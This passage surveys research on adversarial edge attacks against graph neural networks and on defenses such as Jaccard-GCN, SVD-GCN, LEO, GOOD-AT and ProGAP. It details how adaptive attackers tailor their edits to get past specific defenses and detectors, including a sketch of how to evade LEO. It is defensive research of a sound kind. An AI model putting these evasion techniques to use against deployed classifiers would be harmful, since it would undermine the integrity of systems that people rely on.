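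The first term is the classifier's ordinary training loss. The second keeps $S$ close to the graph the defender received, and the third penalizes edges between nodes with different features ($x_u$ is the feature list of node $u$). Penalizing $\lVert S \rVert_*$, the sum of the singular values of $S$, favors low rank, and penalizing $\lVert S \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, favors few edges. $\beta_1$ to $\beta_4$ set the weight of each goal.

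### Seven defenses against informed attackers

Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defenses from major conferences and journals and divided them into categories. Before running any experiments, they selected seven to attack, usually the most cited in a category. Choosing afterwards could have favored the weakest defenses.

The seven defenses were Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, GNNGuard, ProGNN, GRAND, RGCN and Soft-Median-GDC, and did not include EDoG. GRAND trains on randomly altered features, RGCN represents nodes by probability distributions, and Soft-Median-GDC replaces the average over neighbors with something closer to a median.

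Mujkanovic and colleagues ran the experiments on Cora ML and Citeseer, with five random splits of each. The attackers changed the graph either before or after training and targeted either the whole test set or single nodes. For attacks on the whole test set, the budget went up to 15% of all edges. For attacks on single nodes, the researchers chose 120 targets per split from six ranges of degree and allowed changes of up to twice the target's degree.

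They compared transfer attacks with adaptive attacks. In a transfer attack, which most earlier studies had used, the attacker computed changes to the graph against an ordinary GCN and then applied them to the defended model. The adaptive attacker knew the data, the model's weights and every part of the defense.

To test the defenses fairly, Mujkanovic and colleagues tuned most of them to be more robust without reducing their accuracy on clean graphs. They also tuned the undefended GCN, since a poorly tuned baseline would make any defense look useful.

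### How to adapt an attack

An adaptive attack is designed around the defense. If the defense removes certain edges, the attacker excludes them from the search and uses the budget only on edges that will survive. Mujkanovic and colleagues adapted Nettack to Jaccard-GCN by restricting it to edges that pass the similarity threshold, and had a working attack in about half an hour. Xu and colleagues similarly restricted the search when they tested EDoG against an informed attacker.

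Other defenses contain steps that prevent the attacker from computing useful gradients. The attacker can replace such a step with a smoother approximation during the search, provided that the final test uses the unmodified defense. Changing the attacker's loss can also help. In an attack on many nodes, maximizing cross-entropy can waste edge changes on nodes that are already misclassified, when those changes could have flipped the predictions for other nodes.

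SVD-GCN required both restriction and replacement, and took about three days. Ordinary Nettack wasted most of its budget on edges that the approximation would weaken, while small changes to the graph made the gradients of the SVD very unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each change would survive. If $v_1, \dots, v_r$ are the vectors of the patterns that SVD-GCN keeps, they calculated

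$$P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad W_{uv} = \frac{P_{uu} + P_{vv}}{2}$$

The entry $P_{uu}$ lies between 0 and 1 and is high if node $u$ plays a large part in those patterns. If $\delta A$ is the matrix of the attacker's changes and $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, the attacker can then use

$$(A + \delta A)_r \approx A_r + \delta A \circ W$$

The right-hand side has simple gradients, because $A_r$ and $W$ stay fixed while the attacker varies $\delta A$.

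In the graph with two groups of ten papers, every node has $P_{uu} = 0.1$, so an estimated 10% of a false edge survives. The true figure was 19%, but the estimate is good enough to show that the edge will be weak. In real graphs, the strongest patterns usually center on a few nodes with very many edges. If such a node has $P_{uu} = 0.9$ and the target has 0.1, about half of an edge between them survives.

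The resulting attacks on SVD-GCN mostly connected high-degree nodes, which are usually a poor choice of neighbor when attacking an undefended GCN. SVD-GCN thus changed which edges were most harmful, and testing only with attacks on an undefended GCN would have missed the newly harmful edges.

ProGNN was harder to attack because its defense has several interacting parts. The first attacks worked only if the defender trained ProGNN from the same random starting weights the attacker had used. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by optimizing the attack against several copies of ProGNN, each trained from different starting weights. They also left out the low-rank penalty during this optimization because it was slow to compute.

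For single targets, the simplest attack was often the most effective. It tried every possible change to an edge connected to the target or one of its neighbors, ran the defended model after each, kept the most harmful change and repeated the process. This attack needs no gradients and automatically adapts to any defense, but it is practical only when there are few changes to try.

### Accuracy over all budgets

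A defense may do well at one budget and badly at another, so Mujkanovic and colleagues measured accuracy over a range of budgets. At each budget $b$, they recorded the accuracy $c(b)$ that remained after the strongest attack they had found. For attacks on single nodes, they scored each defense by the area under the curve $c(b)$.

For attacks on the whole test set, accuracy keeps falling as the budget grows, and at some point the defender would do better to ignore the edges altogether. The score therefore counts only accuracy above $a_{\text{MLP}}$, the accuracy of an ordinary neural network that uses only the node features:

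$$\text{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \left(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\right) db$$

Here $b_0$ is the budget at which the two accuracies become equal. Mujkanovic and colleagues then rescale the result so that 0 means no better than ignoring the edges and 1 means perfect accuracy.

Suppose the network without edges has an accuracy of 65%. One defense starts at 83% and falls in a straight line to 65% as the attacker changes up to 10% of the edges. The area between its accuracy curve and the 65% line is ½ × 0.10 × 0.18 = 0.009. Another defense starts at 80% and falls in a straight line to 65% at 12% of the edges, for an area of ½ × 0.12 × 0.15 = 0.009. The two get the same score because the second defense's greater robustness offsets its lower accuracy on the clean graph.

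These scores, which Mujkanovic and colleagues call AUC and RAUC (relative AUC), measure how many nodes the classifier labels correctly. They are unrelated to a detector's AUC, and they also apply to defenses such as GRAND that do not rank edges.

### Results of the adaptive attacks

Adaptive attacks lowered the scores by a relative 40% on average compared with transfer attacks, so a score of 0.50 would become 0.30. The difference was statistically significant in 85% of the cases tested.

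In attacks on the whole test set, almost half of the defenses did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others did about the same. Only GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, and it was smaller than their designers had reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less so on Cora ML, so its advantage may not carry over to other graphs.

SVD-GCN had by far the worst results. On Cora ML, its accuracy fell below 24% when the attacker changed only 2% of the edges, or about 100. In one setting it scored below 0.02, meaning the edges were almost useless to it as soon as the attack began.

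The successful attacks also cast doubt on the observations behind the filters. The edges that got past Jaccard-GCN joined nodes of different classes about as often as edges used against an undefended GCN. The attacker could therefore choose neighbors that shared a few words with the target without having to take them from the target's own class. Effective attacks on the undefended GCN could also affect the graph's strong patterns, contrary to what Entezari and colleagues had found for Nettack.

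The attacker against Jaccard-GCN adds only edges that pass the filter, so the filter removes none of them. The same similarity scores could still help a defender find these edges by ranking all edges from least to most similar. If the false edges have similarities of about 0.05 and most clean edges have higher ones, the false edges will appear near the top of the list. The experiments did not measure this, and an attacker who expected such a ranking could choose more similar neighbors.

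Deleting edges was especially effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. A defense that makes added edges less effective can therefore lead the attacker to delete more edges, and a detector of added edges will miss those deletions.

Mujkanovic and colleagues also applied each attack to the other models. In 15 of 16 cases, the attack designed against a defense damaged it more than any attack designed against another model. They published the attacked graphs as a quick first test for new defenses. A defense that fails on any of these graphs is not robust, but passing them all is only weak evidence of robustness. SVD-GCN, for example, would have partly passed without the graphs designed to attack it.

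These results are only upper bounds on robustness, since a better attack could lower the scores further. The comparison with the undefended GCN somewhat favors the defenses, because many researchers have spent years developing attacks on the GCN, while few have attacked each defense.

### The same problem in image classification

The same thing had happened in image research several years earlier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods from seven papers for detecting images that an attacker had altered. They considered attackers who did not know about the detector, attackers who knew everything about it, and attackers who knew how the defender had built it but did not have the trained detector.

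Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers had thought, even against attackers who did not know about them. An informed attacker could evade all ten. Five provided no extra robustness, three provided a little, and two helped only on simple images.

One detector caught 98.5% of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker ignored it. When Carlini and Wagner accounted for the detector in their attack, every attempt succeeded, and the average change to the image had to be only about 10% larger.

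They also found that an obvious choice of loss function for the attacker often made a detector look much more robust than it was. A failed adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence for a defense unless the researchers tried hard to improve the attack.

### Tramèr's link between detection and classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that being able to refuse to answer gives a detector only a limited advantage over a classifier that must answer correctly despite an attack. In this setting, a detector either assigns a class to the whole input or rejects it. It is robust for a clean input at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies that input correctly and either correctly classifies or rejects every altered version within that distance.

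The theorem turns a detector that is robust at distance $\epsilon$ into a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$. It works for any measure of distance that satisfies the usual mathematical rules, and the number of changed edges is one. Suppose a detector is robust for a node's prediction when an attacker changes up to ten edges. A classifier can then handle up to five changes as follows:

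1. It runs the detector on the attacked graph and gives the detector's answer if there is one.
2. If the detector rejects the graph, the classifier searches all graphs within five changes for one that the detector accepts.
3. It gives the detector's answer for that graph.

The search always succeeds, because the clean graph is within five changes of the attacked graph and the detector accepts it. Any graph the search finds is also within five changes of the attacked graph, and therefore within ten of the clean one. Within that distance, the detector never misclassifies a graph it accepts, so its answer must be right.

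Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust to five changes can be turned into a detector robust to ten. The detector rejects a graph if any graph within five changes of it is classified differently.

Neither construction is practical, because the search would have to cover every combination of up to five edge changes. Tramèr instead uses the theorem to check whether a claim about a detector is plausible. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and research on images suggests that a shortage of data, not computing power, limits robustness. A claim that implies a classifier far better than any known one is therefore suspect. The claims for 12 of 14 published image detectors implied such a classifier, and later attacks completely broke many of those detectors.

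The theorem does not show that detectors of adversarial edges must fail. EDoG ranks edges and makes many mistakes, so its AUC of about 0.8 is not a claim of robustness in Tramèr's sense. Detection in the theorem also does not require identifying the false edges. The evidence about data and computing power comes from images, so it may not hold for graphs.

However, a detector that reliably identified false edges would provide a robust classifier without a computationally intensive search. The defender could remove those edges and run an ordinary GCN on the rest, which would work against any attack that only adds edges. Improving on a GCN was difficult in the experiments by Mujkanovic and colleagues, and this is indirect evidence that reliably identifying false edges is also hard when the attacker knows the method.

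No detector can avoid every error when two legitimate graphs differ by only three edges and the same paper belongs to a different class in each. An attacker can turn one graph into the other, so a detector that accepts both will miss the attack, while one that rejects either will reject a legitimate graph. In the artificial graphs of Gosch and colleagues, two or three edges were often enough to change a node's most likely class, so this problem is most serious for nodes with few neighbors.

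### Attackers with less knowledge

Mujkanovic and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker is unlikely to know everything about the model and the data, and that transfer attacks therefore also matter for security. They still recommend adaptive attacks as the standard test, because a defense that survives them is less likely to have undiscovered weaknesses.

Secrecy protects some defenses more than others. To get past Jaccard-GCN, an attacker only has to guess that the defender removes edges between papers with no words in common. The attack on SVD-GCN depends on the structure of the whole graph, which an outsider may not be able to see.

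In May 2026, Ngo and colleagues released a benchmark for the case where neither the attacker nor the defender knows the other's method. They ran more than 450,000 experiments with seven attacks and nine defenses. They used the same procedure to tune every classifier and the attackers' surrogate models on clean data. Many earlier studies had used fixed settings or a single split of the data, which could favor some methods.

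The table gives the average share of targets misclassified on Cora when each of the seven attacks could change one edge. GARNET is a later defense that, like SVD-GCN, rebuilds the graph from its strongest patterns.

| Classifier | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| GCN without a defense | 26.7% | 29.4% |
| Jaccard-GCN | 20.8% | 24.0% |
| GARNET | 18.9% | 20.5% |
| GNNGuard | 7.4% | 8.2% |

GNNGuard was the most robust defense on all three homophilous graphs in the benchmark. With an attack budget of five edges, its average misclassification rate on them was 17.6%, compared with 50.9% for Jaccard-GCN. On graphs with low homophily, similarity is much less reliable, and on one of them GNNGuard removed every edge.

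These results are compatible with those of Mujkanovic and colleagues, who found no clear advantage for GNNGuard when the attacker knew about it. GNNGuard may help on a homophilous graph if the defender can keep its use secret, but relying on that secrecy would be risky.

The benchmark also shows that some transfer attacks are poor tests of a defense. Ngo and colleagues included a simple attack that chooses nodes by their degree and features, without gradients or a surrogate model. On homophilous graphs, it was the weakest of the seven attacks against undefended models. But in the main comparison of defended models, it caused the most errors in 19 of 45 evasion tests and 18 of 45 poisoning tests. The more sophisticated attacks had optimized their edges for an undefended model and lost much of their advantage when transferred to defended ones.

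Ngo and colleagues also ran one gradient-based attack, PRBCD, directly against the defended models and found only marginal differences from the transferred version. They deliberately left out attacks designed to bypass a particular defense. The PRBCD result may therefore overstate the defenses' robustness, because gradients taken through a defense can be useless until the attacker replaces the steps that block them.

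## LEO: an edge scorer trained on the attacked graph itself

Jaccard-GCN and SVD-GCN each apply a fixed rule to the graph, and an attacker who knows the rule can choose edges that satisfy it. Jo and colleagues found the same weakness in the statistics researchers use to argue that an attack would go unnoticed. They instead propose LEO ("learnable edge scorer"), a model that learns from the attacked graph itself which pairs of nodes are likely to be connected.

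### Why the older measures miss attacks

Jo and colleagues examined four measures of noticeability, all of which compare the clean graph with the attacked one. One is Nettack's degree test. The other three use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two distributions:

$$D = \max_x \left|F(x) - F'(x)\right|$$

For degrees, $F(x)$ is the share of nodes in the clean graph with at most $x$ edges, and $F'(x)$ is the corresponding share in the attacked graph. The other two versions compare clustering coefficients and the homophily of individual nodes.

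The homophily measure comes from *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022), which studies attackers who add whole new nodes. It compares the features of a node $u$ with a weighted sum of its neighbors' features:

$$h_u = \cos\left(x_u,\; \sum_{v \in \Gamma(u)} \frac{x_v}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}}\right)$$

Links to dissimilar nodes lower these values, so the paper proposes that an unnoticeable attack should also leave their distribution roughly as it was.

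To test the measures, Jo and colleagues gave the attacker a simple way to evade them. The attacker generates four times as many candidate edges as the budget allows, then adds edges one at a time until it reaches the budget, always choosing the one that keeps the measure lowest. At a 10% attack rate on Cora, it keeps 528 of 2,112 candidates. This reduced the four measures by 64% to almost 100%, while the attack's performance fell by at most 2 percentage points.

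These measures also change little under small attacks because they average over the whole graph. Five added edges change the degrees of at most ten of Cora's 2,708 nodes, so $D$ cannot exceed 0.004. The usual 5% significance threshold for two samples of that size is about 0.037, and about 100 nodes would have to cross the same degree value to reach it. An attacker who spread the changes evenly over ten degree values could add about 500 edges without exceeding the threshold. That is close to the 10% attack rate below which Jo and colleagues found no significant result on Cora.

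Researchers still use such comparisons. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025), which attacks models that combine graphs with text, presents degree and homophily distributions from before and after the attack as evidence of stealth. The homophily distributions are nearly identical, but this is weak evidence that a defender would miss the changes, because a detector may still be able to pick out individual changes when the overall distributions match.

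### How LEO scores an edge

LEO gives each pair of nodes three separate scores and combines them:

$$f(u,v) = \alpha_G\, s_G(u,v) + \alpha_S\, s_S(u,v) + \alpha_P\, s_P(u,v), \qquad \alpha_G + \alpha_S + \alpha_P = 1$$

A high value of $f$ means that the pair probably had an edge in the clean graph, so the suspicion score is $1-f$.

The first score, $s_G$, comes from an ordinary graph neural network, such as a GCN, run on the attacked graph. A bilinear layer like the one in LinkPred compares the network's representations of the two nodes, and a sigmoid maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. This score uses both the features and the edges, but the representations already average in information from neighbors connected by false edges.

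The second score, $s_S$, uses the same kind of comparison on a different graph, which LEO builds by linking each node to the nodes with the most similar learned representations. A false edge between two very different papers is likely to be missing from this graph, so it does less to make them look alike. The third score, $s_P$, ignores the edges and directly measures how close the two nodes are, for example by the cosine similarity of their features.

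LEO calculates the weights $\alpha$, called attention weights, separately for every pair of nodes. For each module, a small neural network takes the elementwise average and maximum of the two nodes' representations as input, so the order of the nodes doesn't affect the result. A softmax then makes the three weights add up to 1.

For example, a false edge might join two papers with few words in common. The first module could still give it 0.8, because the GCN has mixed the two papers' features, while the other two modules give it 0.3 and 0.1. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, $f$ is 0.34 and the suspicion score is 0.66. On a graph where connected nodes seldom have similar features, training can reduce the third module's weight, whereas a fixed filter such as Jaccard-GCN cannot adapt in this way.

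### Training without a clean graph

LEO has no examples of adversarial edges to learn from. It treats every edge in the attacked graph as a positive example and an equal number of randomly chosen unconnected pairs as negative examples. The loss is

$$\sum_{(u,v) \in T_p(k)} L\left(f(u,v), 1\right) + \sum_{(u,v) \in T_n} L\left(f(u,v), 0\right)$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy, $T_n$ contains the negative examples and $T_p(k)$ contains the $k$% of edges that currently look most genuine. Each module also has a loss of its own, which makes training more stable.

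LEO selects among its positives because some of them are adversarial edges. At an attack rate of 10%, Cora has 528 adversarial edges among 5,806, or 9.1%. If LEO drops the lowest-scoring tenth and that tenth includes half of the adversarial edges, the adversarial share of the remaining positives falls to 5.1%. EDoG also filters its training edges, but only once, before it trains its generative model. LEO repeats the selection in every epoch (one round of training), so a genuine edge that it drops early can return once the scores improve.

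Jo and colleagues do not filter the negative examples, so some could be edges that the attacker deleted. This hardly matters because unconnected pairs are so numerous. Even if an attacker had deleted 500 edges from Cora, a random sample of 5,300 unconnected pairs would contain fewer than one deleted edge on average.

A more serious risk is memorization. LEO scores the same edges it was trained on, and a flexible enough model could give all of them high scores because they were positive examples. The filter reduces this risk, and the similarity module cannot memorize edges if it uses only the original features. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) instead leaves the validation and test nodes out of the training graph, so that a defense cannot succeed by memorizing that graph. A defender who has only one attacked graph and wants to score every edge would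 have to hide some edges during training, score them afterwards, and repeat this for the rest.

The negative examples also determine what LEO can learn. Most random pairs of papers are on different subjects and share few words, so LEO learns to tell typical citations from random pairs. It will work against the many attacks whose edges resemble random pairs, but it isn't trained to recognize a false edge between two papers that could plausibly have cited each other.

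### HideNSeek

LEO scores each edge, but comparing attacks requires one number per attack. Jo and colleagues use the AUC of LEO's suspicion scores and call this metric HideNSeek. An attack is noticeable if LEO ranks most of its edges above the clean ones.

Computing HideNSeek requires the clean graph, because the AUC depends on knowing which edges the attacker added. LEO needs only the attacked graph. A defender can therefore use LEO to rank suspicious edges but cannot compute HideNSeek to find out whether an attack took place. Researchers who simulate attacks can compute it, and so can an attacker who has the clean graph.

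HideNSeek measures only the detection of added edges. It counts deleted edges as original ones, so if an attack only deleted edges, there would be nothing to detect and the AUC would be undefined.

Unlike the older measures, HideNSeek does not shrink toward zero when the attack is small. Jo and colleagues found that it was already considerable at an attack rate of 2%, while the older measures usually were not. Part of that difference comes from the scale, because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

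A high AUC can also occur by chance when the attacker adds very few edges. If the attacker adds one edge that looks exactly like the clean ones, its position in the ranking is random, so the AUC will exceed 0.9 one time in ten. Chance matters much less at a 2% attack rate on Cora, where the attacker adds 106 edges. If those edges were indistinguishable from clean ones, the AUC would average 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.03.

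### Detection results

Jo and colleagues compared LEO with 11 other edge-scoring methods on six graphs at an attack rate of 10%. Three are citation networks (Cora, Cora-ML and Citeseer), and LastFMAsia is a network of friendships between users of a music service. The other two, Chameleon and Squirrel, are networks of links between Wikipedia pages and have low homophily.

The five attacks were PGD, Metattack and three that do not use gradients. One adds edges at random. DICE adds random edges between classes and deletes the same number within classes. Structack connects pairs of nodes that lie on few shortest paths and have low Katz scores with each other. Two of the 30 combinations have no results, because Metattack ran out of memory on LastFMAsia and Structack could not add enough edges to Squirrel.

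LEO had the highest AUC in 23 of the remaining 28 cases, including all 15 on the citation networks. The table compares it with four simpler scores in some of the most informative cases. The last column gives each method's lowest AUC across all 28 cases.

| Method | Metattack, Cora | Metattack, Citeseer | PGD, Chameleon | PGD, Squirrel | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEO | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.880 | 0.926 | 0.853 |
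| Cosine similarity | 0.840 | 0.886 | 0.586 | 0.524 | 0.454 |
| Low-rank approximation (SVD) | 0.691 | 0.589 | 0.913 | 0.943 | 0.308 |
| Logistic regression on degrees | 0.549 | 0.461 | 0.943 | 0.951 | 0.252 |
| GCN | 0.696 | 0.617 | 0.899 | 0.900 | 0.560 |

With LEO, about 560 clean edges would rank above an average adversarial edge from Metattack on Cora, compared with about 840 with cosine similarity. On Citeseer, LEO's advantage is only 0.007, which is smaller than the standard deviation of its results over five trials (0.010). A defender with a graph like Citeseer would lose little by using cosine similarity, which compares the features of connected papers and needs no training.

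EDoG's AUCs against Metattack were much lower, at 0.688 on Cora and 0.522 on Citeseer. Xu and colleagues ran separate experiments, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, even plain cosine similarity scored well above EDoG on both graphs, which suggests EDoG made poor use of the papers' words.

Four of the five cases where LEO did not score highest were on Chameleon and Squirrel. Under PGD on Chameleon, six other methods beat it, including logistic regression on the degrees of the two nodes, which reached 0.943. The same regression beat LEO on Squirrel, where the best score (0.955) came from a regression on clustering coefficients. PGD's edges on these graphs evidently follow a structural pattern that a very simple model can use. In the fifth case, PGD on LastFMAsia, a regression on homophily scored 0.896 and LEO 0.853.

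A defender who did not know the attack could not safely choose one of these simpler scores, though. On LastFMAsia, the regression on degrees scored 0.252 against PGD, so adversarial edges usually looked less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing the ranking would have given 0.748, but only a defender who already knew which edges were adversarial could tell that it needed reversing. Cosine similarity works well on citation networks but is close to guessing on the Wikipedia graphs.

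LEO's lowest AUC is therefore a better argument for it than its number of wins. LEO's AUC stayed above 0.85 in every case, while each of the other methods in the table fell to 0.56 or lower in at least one. Jo and colleagues also tested LEO with different combinations of its three modules and found that all three contributed.

LEO finds edges that do not fit the graph, as its training would suggest, but the results do not show that it recognizes harmful edges in particular. On Cora, its AUC was 0.894 against both Metattack and edges added at random, so in these experiments both kinds of edge fit the graph about equally badly.

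### Removing the suspicious edges

Jo and colleagues also used LEO to purify attacked graphs. They removed the edges with the highest suspicion scores, trained a classifier on the remaining graph, and compared its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on the attacked graph. They tested three classifiers this way: GCN, RGCN and Chen and colleagues' MedianGCN, which takes the median over a node's neighbors.

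LEO consistently improved all three classifiers. The other filters in the comparison were based on Jaccard similarity, SVD, GNNGuard and MetaGC, a method for clustering noisy graphs. With MedianGCN, accuracy after filtering with LEO was up to 12.4% better than with the second-best method. Removing edges helped MedianGCN even though it already limits the influence of unusual neighbors.

The attack rate was 10% throughout, and every filter removed the same number of edges. The comparison of rankings is therefore fair, but it doesn't address how many edges a real defender should remove when the attack rate is unknown.

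As a rough calculation, suppose the suspicion scores of genuine and adversarial edges on Cora follow bell curves with the same spread, and the AUC is 0.894. If the attacker has added 528 edges and the defender removes 528, about 280 of the removed edges will be adversarial and about 250 genuine. If the attacker has added only 53 and the defender still removes 528, about 36 will be adversarial and 490 genuine. The AUC is the same in both cases, but in the second the defender removes almost 14 genuine edges for each adversarial one.

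Better features might narrow the gap between LEO and simple filters. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) removes edges between nodes whose text representations, produced by language models, have low cosine similarity. On two citation graphs, Pubmed and Tape-arxiv23, this made classifiers significantly more accurate than no defense, and some did better than classifiers trained on the clean graph. Jo and colleagues' cosine baseline compared only word lists on the citation networks, so it may understate how well this approach can work when the full text is available. As with LEO's filter, however, the defender must still choose a cutoff.

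### An attacker who knows about LEO

The main adaptive experiment uses PGD, with a GCN trained on the clean graph as the victim. Jo and colleagues first generate all the attack edges for a rate of 10%. In the ordinary version they add these edges in random order. In the adaptive version they add the same edges in the order that keeps the noticeability score as low as possible at each step. They then plot noticeability against the accuracy of the GCN for both versions and calculate

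$$\text{bypassable rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{area under the adaptive curve}}{\text{area under the ordinary curve}}$$

For example, if the adaptive attacker lowers the average noticeability from 0.9 to 0.8 while doing the same damage, the rate is 11%. HideNSeek had lower rates than the older measures. On LastFMAsia, its rate was 85.19% lower than the second-best measure's, and the smallest advantage Jo and colleagues report works out at about 28%.

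The adaptive attacker in this experiment can only postpone the most suspicious edges. Both versions of the attack end with the same graph, so adapting gains nothing at the full attack rate. If PGD has chosen 100 edges that LEO detects easily, this attacker must still add them eventually, whereas a real attacker would replace them with others. Jo and colleagues explain that generating new attack edges for every budget would have taken too long.

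They did give the attacker more choice in another test, which repeats the experiment run on the older measures, this time targeting HideNSeek. HideNSeek fell by a smaller percentage than any of the four older measures. An online appendix covers further adaptive scenarios.

However, percentage reductions are a poor way to compare these measures. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic can fall by 100%, to zero, but an AUC that falls from 0.9 to 0.5, where LEO would be no better than guessing, has dropped by only 44%. That is less than the smallest reduction for any of the older measures. The bypassable rate has the same problem if the areas are measured from zero. In the example above, where noticeability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the rate is only 11%, although LEO loses a quarter of its advantage over guessing. For a defender, the AUC that remains after the adaptive attack is more informative than the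 percentage drop.

*Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) tests its own edge detector more strictly. Its adaptive attacker has access to the graph, the labels, the trained detector and the classifier, and searches for the changes that do the most damage *after* purification. A comparable attacker against LEO would use LEO's scores to choose every edge from the start.

Such an attack looks feasible. Once LEO is trained, most of its scoring steps are smooth, so an attacker could add a penalty for suspicious edges to PGD's objective and follow the combined gradient. The graph of most similar nodes changes abruptly, but the attacker could hold it fixed for a few steps at a time. Alternatively, the attacker could use the genetic algorithm in *EvA*, which doesn't need gradients.

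Because the defender trains LEO after the attack, the attacker might also have to optimize against several trained copies, as with ProGNN. But retraining could help the attacker, because every false edge that survives the filter becomes a positive example. A few hundred similar false edges could train LEO to score edges of that kind as normal.

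## Detectors trained on simulated attacks

LEO learns what false edges look like from random pairs of unconnected nodes, but real attackers don't choose their edges at random. A defender can get more realistic examples by running a known attack on a clean graph. The defender labels the edges the attack adds as adversarial and the original edges as genuine, then trains a classifier to tell them apart.

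*Transferring Robustness for Graph Neural Network Against Poisoning Attacks* (2019) was an early version of this idea. It used Metattack to choose false edges for several clean graphs, trained a network on all of them, and then fine-tuned the network on the graph that needed protection.

### Li and colleagues' out-of-distribution detector

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, start from a weakness of adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to give the same answers on attacked inputs as on the originals. An attack on a graph can change a node's true class, so the classifier may learn a wrong answer. But an added edge is separate from the genuine ones, so a defender who identifies it can remove it. Small changes spread over an image can't be removed this way.

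Li and colleagues treat genuine edges as samples from one distribution and adversarial edges as "out of distribution" (OOD), meaning that they come from a different one. Their method, GOOD-AT, has five steps:

1. Train a two-layer GCN on the clean graph and keep its weights fixed from then on.
2. Attack the clean graph with PGD.
3. Describe each edge by the GCN's outputs for its two ends on the attacked graph, followed by the original features of both ends.
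4. Train a small neural network to separate the added edges from the original ones.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 to get more detectors, up to 20 in total.

The description of an edge between $u$ and $v$ is

$$e_{uv} = \left[\,f_\theta(A',X)_u,\; f_\theta(A',X)_v,\; x_u,\; x_v\,\right]$$

On Cora this is a list of 2,880 numbers: seven class scores and 1,433 original features for each of the two nodes. The original features are included because an attack can distort the GCN's outputs. The detectors differ because PGD ends with a random draw, so each attack adds different edges.

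The defender purifies an attacked graph by removing every edge that at least one detector flags. This rule finds more adversarial edges than a majority vote would, but it produces more false alarms. If each of 20 detectors flagged 1% of the genuine edges and their errors were independent, together they would flag 18%. The false alarms seem to do little harm to the classifier. On the clean Cora graph, its accuracy was 85.3% with 20 detectors and 84.5% with five. When PGD changed 15% of the edges, its accuracy was 76.8% with 20 detectors and 73.4% with five.

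GOOD-AT needs a clean graph for training, but a defender with a clean copy of the attacked graph wouldn't need a detector. The method makes more sense when new nodes join a graph the defender already trusts, and Li and colleagues tested this case by hiding the test nodes during training. When PGD changed 10% of the edges, GOOD-AT was 76.0% accurate on Cora, compared with 59.3% for an undefended GCN and 70.3% for Jaccard-GCN. On Citeseer, GOOD-AT was 69.2% accurate and the undefended GCN was 49.8% accurate.

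Li and colleagues also tested GOOD-AT on the attacked graphs that Mujkanovic and colleagues had published as a first test for new defenses. On Cora, GOOD-AT's RAUC was between 0.54 and 0.58 for every group of evasion attacks, while a classifier that lost no accuracy would score 0.61. The undefended GCN scored as low as 0.32. GOOD-AT had the best score in seven of the eight groups. The exception was the group designed against SVD-GCN, which barely hurt other models. However, none of these attacks were designed to defeat GOOD-AT.

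The detectors cover evasion only. For poisoning, Li and colleagues use a different defense that doesn't score edges.

### A pretrained detector with prompts

GOOD-AT has to simulate new attacks for every graph. ProGAP, the method in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, trains a detector once on a large clean graph and then adapts it to smaller graphs, which may already contain adversarial edges. The defender therefore needs a large clean graph, but not a clean copy of the graph they want to protect.

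The detector has two parts. One takes the same inputs as GOOD-AT and gives each edge a score $t_{uv}$. The other is the cosine similarity $s_{uv}$ of the two nodes' features. A learned weight $\alpha$ combines them:

$$d_{uv} = \alpha\, t_{uv} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{uv}$$

Training on PGD's edges pushes $d_{uv}$ toward 1 for genuine edges and toward 0 for added ones.

On a new graph the detector's weights stay frozen, although nodes there may have different degrees and less similar neighbors. ProGAP makes up for this with prompts. In this setting a prompt is not text but a list of numbers that the defender adds to a node's features before running the detector. There are two:

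- The degree prompt is for parts of the graph where nodes have few edges, since a single false edge can change a prediction there.
- The similarity prompt is for parts where nodes already differ from their neighbors, which makes a false edge harder to notice.

To place the degree prompt, ProGAP first finds nodes whose degree is below $\mu_d - H\sigma_d$, where $\mu_d$ and $\sigma_d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the degrees and $H$ is the average cosine similarity of connected nodes. With a mean of 4, a standard deviation of 5 and $H = 0.2$, the threshold is 3, so ProGAP selects nodes with one or two edges. It then adds the prompt to nodes that connect mainly to these low-degree nodes, because the effects of an attack spread to neighbors. The similarity prompt works the same way, but uses each node's average similarity to its neighbors instead of its degree. A node that qualifies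 for both prompts gets a weighted sum of the two.

The defender learns the two prompts on the new graph. In each round, the frozen detector scores the edges, the defender removes those below a threshold, and a classifier trains on what remains. The defender then updates the prompts to lower the classifier's loss. Labels are scarce, so ProGAP uses the most confident predictions of a network that ignores the edges as extra labels. The process took 4 seconds on Cora and 10 seconds on PubMed, a citation network of about 20,000 papers. SVD-GCN took about as long on Cora but 170 seconds on PubMed.

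### Does training on one attack help against another?

Li and colleagues trained GOOD-AT on PGD and tested it on two other attacks, PR-BCD and GR-BCD. When the attacker changed 15% of Cora's edges, accuracy was 82.0% and 83.2% against these two, compared with 81.6% against PGD. The column headings in the published table are misprinted, so it is unclear which figure belongs to which attack. Li and colleagues suggest that because an edge is either present or absent, attackers have few options, and different algorithms end up choosing similar edges. But this was an easy test, since PR-BCD, for example, is a close relative of PGD that optimizes over random blocks of node pairs instead of all pairs at once.

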